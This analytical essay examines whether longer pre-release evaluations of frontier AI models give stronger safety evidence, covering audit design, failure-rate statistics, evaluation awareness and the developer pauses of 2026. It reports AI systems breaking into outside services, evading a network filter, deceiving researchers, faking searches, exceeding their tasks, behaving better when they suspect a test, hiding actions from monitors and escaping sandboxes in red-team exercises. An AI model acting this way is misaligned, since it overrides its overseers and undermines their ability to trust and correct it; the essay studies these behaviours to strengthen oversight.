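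OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside organisations to work inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that they will have less access than chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Apollo's part is the closest to a deep audit. Its team of six will spend four months examining whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. The team will see training data, unreleased models and versions saved during training.

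Six people working full time for four months would put in roughly 4,000 hours, compared with the 240 that the blue team had for the main sandbagging game. They would also have much better access and far more calendar time than Apollo had for Astra. If they found more, nobody could tell which of these improvements was responsible.

Still, the arrangement shows that a long audit need not delay a release by the same amount. An embedded team can learn how the company trains its models, search the data and test its tools while the next model is in training. It might then need only two or three weeks with the finished model, compared with eight for a team starting from scratch.

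### An experiment to settle it

Researchers could measure the value of calendar time directly. They would plant a hidden goal in a model, recruit auditors of similar skill, and give them all the same access and tools. They would then assign each auditor or team at random to one of three kinds of audit:

- one person for one week
- one person for eight weeks
- eight people for one week

More labour helps if eight people do better than one in the same week. If one person also does better in eight weeks than eight people do in one week, calendar time matters too, because the total labour is the same. Some of the models should be harmless, because otherwise auditors could get a perfect score by accusing every model. The auditors should also state their confidence, to show whether a longer audit makes them more accurate or only more certain.

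A proper test would need many auditors. Suppose the true success rates were 20% for one person in one week and 60% for one person in eight weeks. Researchers would need about 23 audits of each length to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. With a new group of people for every audit, the experiment would take 230 auditors, more than a third of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 estimate. Anthropic considers it almost impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results.

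Researchers could make the trial smaller by having each auditor investigate several models with different hidden goals, though never the same model twice. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models and their agent, so researchers could start by raising the limit of 25,000 tokens and seeing how quickly the gains level off. They could then vary how many hours people spend checking the agent's findings. These tests would mostly measure the effect of extra labour, so a smaller trial with human auditors would still have to compare one week with eight.

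Testing whether more auditors can substitute for more time doesn't require a pause or a new frontier model. If eight people can do in one week what one person does in eight weeks, a developer can avoid most of the delay by hiring more auditors. If they can't, auditors will have a much stronger argument for asking developers to wait.

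## Does longer evaluation give stronger evidence?

An audit's success depends on someone having the right idea, so it is hard to predict what eight more weeks would add. The benefit of more time is easier to predict when evaluators run many similar tests and count how often the model fails, because they can calculate how strong the evidence from a given number of tests without a failure would be.

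### The rule of three

Suppose a developer sets a new model office tasks that each take a week, and watches for seriously harmful actions, such as deleting a customer's records. If the model fails in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The developer can rule out any value of p that would make a clean record very unlikely. With 5% as the cut-off,

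(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A model with a higher failure rate would get through all n trials without failing less than one time in twenty.

The table applies the rule to two waiting periods. Anthropic keeps a new model out of its capabilities research for 14 days, and the longest legal wait Amodei proposes is 90 days.

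| Time | Runs at once | Completed runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 90 days | 1,000 | 12,000 | 0.025% |
| 14 days | 6,000 | 12,000 | 0.025% |

A 90-day evaluation allows twelve full weeks of testing and gives a bound on the failure rate six times tighter than a 14-day evaluation does. If the model fails on average once in 5,000 runs, going from 2,000 runs to 12,000 raises the chance of seeing at least one failure from 33% to 91%.

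But a developer with six times as many chips can complete the same 12,000 runs in fourteen days. The total computing is the same, since 6,000 runs a week for two weeks use as much as 1,000 a week for twelve. The developer needs all the chips at once, so computing capacity, rather than time, limits the bound.

Neither option covers nearly as many tasks as people give these models. A failure rate of 0.025% would still mean 250 failures in a million tasks. To show that fewer than one failure is expected in a million tasks, the developer would need about three million runs without a failure, which would take 1,000 parallel copies more than 57 years.

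### Long tasks and repeated repairs

Extra chips don't help when the task is long. If the developer wants to see how a model behaves over a month-long project, no run will finish within fourteen days, while ninety days are enough for three in succession. Evaluators can save some time by starting the model halfway through a project, with a record of an earlier model's work. This would miss faults that build up through the new model's own choices, such as a small lie in the first week that it has to cover up in the third.

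Repairs take calendar time too. As a made-up example, suppose one round of finding a fault, diagnosing it, retraining and retesting takes three weeks and has a 50% chance of fixing the fault.

| Time | Complete repair loops | Chance of fixing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | 0% |
| 6 weeks | 2 | 75% |
| 60 days | 2 | 75% |
| 90 days | 4 | 94% |

If each loop of repair and retest takes three weeks, fourteen days are too short for even one attempt. Sixty days allow two loops, the same as six weeks, because three would take 63 days. A developer could also try four different repairs at once. If their chances of success were independent, one loop would be as good as four in a row, but engineers who have misunderstood the cause will probably get all four wrong, and they will learn this only from the retest.

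Retraining also changes the model, so clean runs from before the repair no longer count in full. Suppose the developer spends the last week of each loop retesting. After four loops, it has 1,000 clean runs of the final model and a bound of 0.3%, which is worse than the 0.15% it could have had after two weeks of testing a model that needed no repair. With more chips, it could do more runs in that final week and get a tighter bound.

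Engineers can avoid part of a ninety-day wait by catching a fault during training, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7's reward hacking. The wait is most useful for faults that appear only in the finished model.

### Failures come in clusters

The rule of three assumes that each run is a separate chance to fail. Real runs often share a task, a set of tools or a misunderstanding, so if one goes well, the others probably will too.

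In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of seven models in 122 runs. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. IT Brief UK reports that AISI traced the incident to a single challenge, and that some of its runs were misconfigured.

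About 8% of the runs therefore included a failure. If the evaluators had left out that challenge and seen no failures in 122 runs on other challenges, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 2.5% on the failure rate. The runs also may not have been independent, since one Mythos 5 agent published its account details so that agents in other runs could use them.

The effect on the bound can be very large. Suppose the developer's 12,000 runs consist of 100 different tasks, each repeated 120 times. If the model either always fails at a task or never does, repetition adds nothing, so the developer has only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3% instead of 0.025%. For less extreme cases, survey statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how similar the results within a task are, from 0 to 1. Even with a ρ of 0.1,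 12,000 runs are equivalent to only about 930 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.3%.

Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra has the same weakness. The model falsified no data in 20,000 runs that included a warning, which gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification, but only for that task with that warning. To learn about other situations, evaluators need more tasks. Writing them takes people and time, though evaluators can do most of it before the model exists.

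The tasks also have to resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to achieve this at OpenAI by taking real conversations with an older model and having the new model write the next reply. They estimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", which means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause appears to have been a difference between the simulation and the real product. A larger sample would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

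### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness can make nearly every run unrepresentative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same findings, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

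In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it considers that it may be under test, and only the other 4% of runs show how it would behave in ordinary use. Only 480 of the 12,000 runs would then be informative, and the bound would rise from 0.025% to about 0.6%. After fourteen days there would be only 80 informative runs and a bound of nearly 4%. Getting back to 0.025% would take 300,000 runs, even if the tasks that raise no suspicion are otherwise typical.

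If the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, the original bound still holds. A model can also consider whether it is being tested and decide that it isn't. So 96% of the evidence is open to doubt, but evaluators need separate experiments to find out how much of it is wrong.

Those experiments give conflicting results on the direction of the error. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. For the slightly older Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, but a clean record would be misleading if models behave better when they know they are being measured.

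Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six OpenAI models did worse in a safety test than in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they come across while working. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

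Telling a model only that it was being tested did not significantly change its success rate. Its belief about the test's purpose mattered much more. Models that correctly guessed that they should respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought they should resist malicious instructions hidden in the text succeeded 22.8% of the time. The second group may have ignored a genuine warning because they took it for a trick. Test and real cases were matched only approximately, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But when Hsu and Arnesen changed the stated purpose experimentally, success rates moved in the expected directions.

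*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic, using tools that read a model's internal activity, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. Anthropic published little about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, and without that information nobody can correct the bound.

A clean record is also weak evidence if a model with bad aims could have produced it on purpose, as Redwood Research argued in July 2026. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has bad aims, and a model with good aims always passes the tests. If a model with bad aims would recognise the tests and pass nine times in ten, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 9%. If it would pass only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 1%. Running similar tests for ninety days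 would add little if the model can pass them all in the same way. Redwood Research suggests measuring the abilities a model would need to evade detection, such as noticing tests and controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and using the results to judge how much to trust a clean record.

Seeing a failure is more informative than seeing none, which may teach an evaluator very little. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thinks the setting is simulated.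 One serious failure therefore gives an evaluator a reason to act immediately.

### Learning more from fewer tests

Some methods can estimate the risk of rare failures without waiting for one to happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed at Anthropic. It estimates the probability that each question will produce a harmful answer. This probability may be tiny but is rarely zero, whereas an ordinary test records only whether a single answer was harmful.

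They then used the ten riskiest questions in the sample to extrapolate to larger numbers of questions. If p is the probability of a harmful answer, their method assumes that −ln(−ln p) for the riskiest questions rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. Suppose the riskiest question in a typical hundred has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 0.1% chance. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions then multiplies −ln p by 0.75, so the riskiest in 100,000 should have about a 2% chance. The developer can therefore predict a fairly serious weakness even if it has not seen a harmful answer.

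Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to show whether a problem deserves attention, though a factor of ten is larger than the difference between the fourteen-day and ninety-day bounds. The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same population as those people will ask. It would be harder to use for week-long tasks, because estimating a small probability for each task could require thousands of runs, and it can't correct for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

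A newer version needs less extrapolation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 questions (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each) to estimate the risk from the rest, and found the estimates reliable. But the rest was only a little more than twice as large as the sample, which makes the prediction much easier than if it were a hundred times as large.

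Simulated deployment deals more directly with evaluation awareness. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones. In the 13 cases where the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, however, the simulations' forecasts were on average no better than assuming no change from the previous model.

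They also tested how far a large sample can rule out a new kind of misbehaviour. With about 700,000 real replies and no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.0004% on the failure rate. Their bound was 0.00286%, almost seven times higher, because they assumed their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Even a sample of this size is weak evidence about the rarest disasters. A simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million.

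These methods let developers do most of the work before the pause, including collecting conversations, building the simulator and checking its predictions on older models. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the responses of software tools, and improved the imitation until another model could hardly tell it from real responses. Developers will still have to make some adjustments once the model is finished, because a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next, as Infobae reports from OpenAI's experience.

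### The hardest tests

Evaluators can also make each test harder instead of running more tests. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed *limit evals*, the hardest tests of a dangerous ability that anyone could run and use for important decisions. One such test might check whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Most tests at the time were much easier than anything that could cause a catastrophe, so it was reassuring when a model failed them but hard to interpret when it passed.

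Limit evals would be slow and expensive. Karnofsky wanted them as a backstop in case AI advanced quickly, and as a target for designing cheaper tests. If every model that fails a cheaper test would also fail the limit eval, developers need to run the limit eval only on models that pass the cheaper test.

AI has since advanced so quickly that the backstop is hard to maintain. Anthropic's long laboratory trial of biological risk was close to Karnofsky's example, and stronger models were available by the time it finished. AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test was solved the first time AISI used it, and that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive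 Capabilities*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The test was still worth building, since it separated the new models from the old one and showed that the new models could break into a well-secured simulated network. It did not show the limit of what they could do, which would take a harder test to find. The simulation also had no human defenders, so it couldn't show whether the models would get past a good security team.

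For planning a pause, how long Zero Energy took to build and how long it takes to run matter more than its result. Evaluators could run it several times in a day, but they could not have built it during a ninety-day pause. If they want a test this difficult, they have to start building it before a pause is granted, and they should probably make it harder than current models seem to require.

### When has a longer evaluation changed a decision?

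A tighter bound on the failure rate is useful to a developer only if it could change the developer's decision. A company that would release a model with a failure rate of either 0.15% or 0.025% gains nothing from the extra runs.

Testing sometimes changes what developers do. According to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that people could get round the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol more easily than before, and then adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. But a short, fixed set of tests can catch a decline like this, so the case supports testing but not a longer wait.

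To measure the effect of waiting, a developer could record on day 14 what it would do if it had to decide then, such as release, restrict or retrain the model. It would give this record to an outside evaluator, continue testing until day 90, and compare the two decisions. For every change, the evaluator would ask whether more chips or staff could have produced the same finding by day 14. A fault that appears in the 9,000th run of a week-long task would not count as a benefit of waiting, because the developer could have done all 12,000 runs at the same time, within two weeks. A fault that appears only in the fourth week of a month-long project would count, as would one that engineers discover while retesting a repair.

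The later decision should also turn out to be better. If the developer releases the model after several repairs, it can compare the failure rates it predicted on day 14 and day 90 with those in real use. Without this comparison, a repair that only taught the model to pass the tests would count as a success. Williams and colleagues showed that a developer can do something similar when they registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at what happened after its release.

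Even ten long evaluations in a row that changed no decision would not settle the question. By the same calculation as before, longer evaluations might still change up to 26% of decisions. Developers would get an answer sooner if they pooled their records.

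## How developers used the delays of 2026

Developers stopped or held back work several times in 2026, which provides some evidence of how long they delay and how they use the time. These were the main delays.

| Developer and dates | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Mythos, a new model | About four months |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
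| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest reinforcement learning run | Perhaps five weeks |
| OpenAI, until 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, from 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text, and reinforcement learning usually comes later. Of the delays whose length is known, only the Mythos delay was clearly long enough for an eight-week audit.

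### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

When OpenAI learned in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it stopped all jobs on its research computers in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run on hold.

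OpenAI had another reason for caution on 7 August, when internal tests suggested that its unreleased model Astra might be able to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that the company had told the government it would delay the release.

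OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, with the largest training run still on hold, the company's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Some of these may have been safety experiments, but a company can apparently hold back its biggest training run without slowing most of its research.

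OpenAI used the time mainly for security and monitoring. Engineers isolated programs that run code written by a model, cut risky jobs off from the internet and had AI models attack the new defences. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. In the new system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing power. If a serious breach seems likely, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

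The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers, an alignment tax that OpenAI will keep paying after the pause. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the break-in investigation probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

The stop also interrupted safety research. On 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure computers, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Researchers need a safe environment to run a dangerous model in if they are to study it during a pause, and OpenAI had to build much of that environment after the pause began.

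OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August. If the hold began when OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, it lasted between five and six weeks. The dates of the two-week stop are also uncertain. Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI did not answer reporters who asked when it had begun.

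In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with prohibited hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a trap based on the break-in, which gave each model a very hard hacking task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that recognised the trap would also have left the systems alone.

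It is also hard to say how much the delay contributed. OpenAI describes Astra's better alignment as the culmination of several long-running projects, which must have started well before July. The trap was new, and researchers could design it only because they had learned from the incident what to look for.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog got past a weak network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, which its task did not allow. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half more hours. Staff had expected it to shut down automatically and were confused when it didn't.

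The incident was a useful test of the summer's repairs. The monitors detected the problem quickly, but the company was slow to act on the warning. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which means it began on 20 September, the day of the incident. But the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' conduct on federal websites, which would make the pause only six days long. OpenAI may have stopped some work on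 the 20th and more on the 25th, or waited five days to announce the pause.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it trains and tests models. Researchers gave the agents code and hints. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, and used them to move between systems and reach the live internet. Engineers fixed the flaws and tightened the network restrictions. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February but had not released a new version.

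Eleven days were enough for this work partly because a successful escape is easy to recognise. AI agents can try many attacks at once, and engineers know that an attack has worked when it reaches the internet. An auditor looking for a hidden goal has no signal that clear. OpenAI judged the new protections good enough to resume training, but conceded that later models might find other ways to escape.

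### Two models held back

GPT-6.1 Astra was due for release in October and was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things its tasks did not call for. OpenAI cancelled the launch during its training stop, though it had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before.

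This is the clearest case in 2026 of test results changing a developer's decision. As far as outsiders can tell, it didn't require a long evaluation. The tests caught the faults before the planned release date, as people who favour low-investment planning would hope, though a model that hid the same faults better might have passed.

Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date, so good behaviour in one version may not carry over to the next. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra came from the large run that restarted on 28 August. If it did, the stricter requirements OpenAI had introduced over the summer were not enough to prevent these faults.

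Little is publicly known about how OpenAI dealt with the faults before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. That model's system card describes a change in refusals, but the change was a response to users getting round the safeguards and would not stop a model from deceiving its testers. OpenAI might have retrained GPT-6.1 Astra, gone back to an earlier version or started again. Knowing which it did would help others estimate how long such a repair takes.

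The withdrawn model could also be useful for research. A model that learned to deceive researchers without anyone intending it may be close to the kind of stand-in for a schemer that the alignment roadmap describes as most valuable. Whether OpenAI kept the model for this purpose is unknown.

Anthropic held back a model for much longer. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had kept Mythos back from February to June, and had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by doing so. A leading company that gives up four months is behaving much as Greenblatt's Plan C assumes, and outside auditors could have used all of that time. But the post, as quoted, doesn't describe what researchers did during the delay.

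At least one other deployment was delayed that summer. In June, thezvi's *AI #173* discussed a pause that had lasted seven days so far, and gave slightly less than even odds that it would end by 1 July. The post also discusses whether filters can block requests for help with hacking without making a model useless for programming, which is a question about misuse that an audit for hidden goals would not answer.

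### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The essay also outlines possible legislation that would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The legislation would also limit the use of AI to build stronger AI and the overall pace of development. Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following this framework voluntarily.

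Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes an October filing, made before Anthropic's shares went on sale, in which the company told investors it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. According to the filing, the delay was meant to prevent theft of its weights and intellectual property. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay. If so, Anthropic first explained the decision as a security measure and only later gave alignment as a reason too.

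By the end of November, Anthropic had done or begun a good deal of work. Mathur reports that it had:

- found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems
- set up highly restricted groups of computers for training and running its most sensitive models
- started to replace software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write
- begun to improve its pretraining data and the environments it uses for reinforcement learning
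- begun to check whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training.

The number of fixes is hard to interpret. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes them to the delay. But a delay that began in November had lasted at most 30 days when Amodei announced the total, so the company would have had to make 600 fixes a day. That may be possible when AI finds the faults, but the company probably fixed many of them before the delay. The total also doesn't show how many of the faults could have led to a stolen model.

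Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 additional staff to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders, may turn out to matter more. In six weeks, a hundred people working 40 hours a week would work 24,000 hours, about six times the labour of Apollo's planned four-month investigation at OpenAI. However, Anthropic was still moving them on 30 November. A six-week delay ending on 1 January would have started on 20 November, so anyone who changed jobs on the day of the announcement would have missed the first ten days. Most would then have needed time to learn the new work.

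Smaller-scale research seems to have continued, since Anthropic would otherwise have had no new algorithms to check. Anthropic also kept selling new products, and Tech Trenches points out that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. But UNN reports that the company had postponed full internal use of one frontier model and held back new frontier models from general release. The delay is still running in early December, and it is too soon to tell whether the next model will be any safer.

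### The waiting period before a model builds its successor

Anthropic now keeps each new frontier model out of its capabilities research for 14 days. Today's models can't build the next generation without people, but Amodei thinks they may be able to soon. The company calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

The cost of waiting depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose it lets capabilities researchers work g times as fast as they could with the old one. If they have to wait w days, they lose

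w(1 − 1/g)

days of progress, measured at the faster speed. The table compares Anthropic's 14 days with the legal wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

A fixed wait therefore slows development very little after a small improvement and much more after a large one, when caution matters most. UNN cites a METR study that found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. That figure covers all of Anthropic's AI help, so a single new model probably speeds up progress by much less than a factor of two, and the 14-day rule probably delays Anthropic by less than a week each time.

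The proposed legal wait could have a much larger effect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If a 60-day wait had applied from each release, the second wait would have begun before the first ended, and the company's capabilities researchers would have been using older models throughout. But Amodei's proposal covers only models much more capable than earlier ones, so the law's effect would depend heavily on how it defined "much more capable".

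Because safety research is exempt, safety researchers can use the new model up to two weeks before their colleagues. This could be a real advantage if the model is good at research. Deciding what counts as safety research is difficult. For example, Anthropic lists better training environments and cleaner data among its alignment measures, but both could also make a model more capable. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself what counts.

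Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors, which is plausible because no other developer is waiting.

### Can outsiders check?

The strongest objection to Anthropic's delay is that the company supplied all the evidence for it. Outsiders can't confirm the old start date or the new one, and Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic alone decides whether the security and alignment work is good enough. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus risks legal trouble, but doubts that the delay was a serious sacrifice, because the products that bring in money came out on time.

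OpenAI faced similar criticism in August. tbreak quotes Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at the University of Cambridge, calling OpenAI's announcement "the case for safety by press release". Neff questioned whether voluntary safeguards can work without government oversight.

*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) points to a passage in Amodei's September essay conceding that Anthropic's long safety reports contain only what the company chooses to include. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He proposes having outside evaluators work inside the company, as supervisors do in some banks, and giving regulators the power to block training or release when the risk is unacceptable.

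Evaluators with this kind of access could check some parts of the delay easily. A pretraining run occupies a huge number of chips for weeks, so they should notice if one started early. They would find it harder to establish that the run would otherwise have begun in November. They would need old schedules and computing reservations, and even schedules made in good faith often slip for ordinary reasons. Whether the safeguards are good enough to resume is a matter of judgement, and at present Anthropic can ignore the evaluators' opinion.

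In a response to the November essay, thezvi says the complaint that evaluators are getting less access than promised applies to Anthropic too, and attributes the limited access partly to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. thezvi also questions whether audits will have any force. An evaluator who thinks January is too soon can tell the public, but only a regulator with the powers Amodei proposes could stop the run.

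Outsiders have seen more of OpenAI's safeguards than of its pauses. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the safeguards, including one that let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October, three weeks after training had resumed.

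### Repair or research?

In September, Amodei named four uses for extra time. The table sorts the work that the two companies described under each of them.

| Use | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational excellence | Isolation, wider monitoring | Software patches, tighter network limits | Security fixes, restricted computers |
| Alignment | Better reward models, more alignment training | – | Better training data and environments |
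| Interpretability | Detectors that read internal activity | – | – |
| Testing and evaluation | Small training runs, trap based on the break-in | Escape attempts by AI agents | Checks on new algorithms |

Most of the work was repairing or strengthening systems that the companies already knew were too weak, and much of it was ordinary computer security. This was worth doing, because a leaky sandbox is dangerous whatever the model's aims are, and a developer cannot control a stolen model. But most of it did not teach anyone how a model comes to have bad aims.

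Some of the work was closer to research. OpenAI used smaller training runs to look for evidence of alignment before restarting the large one, which may have produced new knowledge. The trap and the escape attempts also revealed things nobody had known, though the escapes revealed more about the software than about the models. The detectors apply interpretability, and companies had used similar ones before. Neither company describes using a delay for a deep audit of a finished model.

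One reason may be the kind of activity the delays stopped. Anthropic's delay gave auditors no new model to examine. OpenAI's September pause covered internal use of its frontier models, so most experiments on them would have been impossible while it lasted. The models held back from release would have suited an audit better, but the public knows least about what happened to them.

The amount of repair work also suggests that a short pause may leave little time for research if basic security is not already in order. If engineers need the first three weeks of a six-week delay to secure the computers, researchers who depend on those computers have only three weeks left. Developers could have done much of this work earlier. OpenAI could have extended its monitoring before July to cover all training with tools, and Anthropic did not need a pause to address its 18,000 security issues.

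### Did anyone have a plan?

OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework, the policy in which it sets danger thresholds for its models, when it paused work on 7 August. The framework already described the level of hacking ability that Astra seemed to be approaching. The pause shows that a threshold set in advance can lead a company to slow down even when a valuable model is nearly ready.

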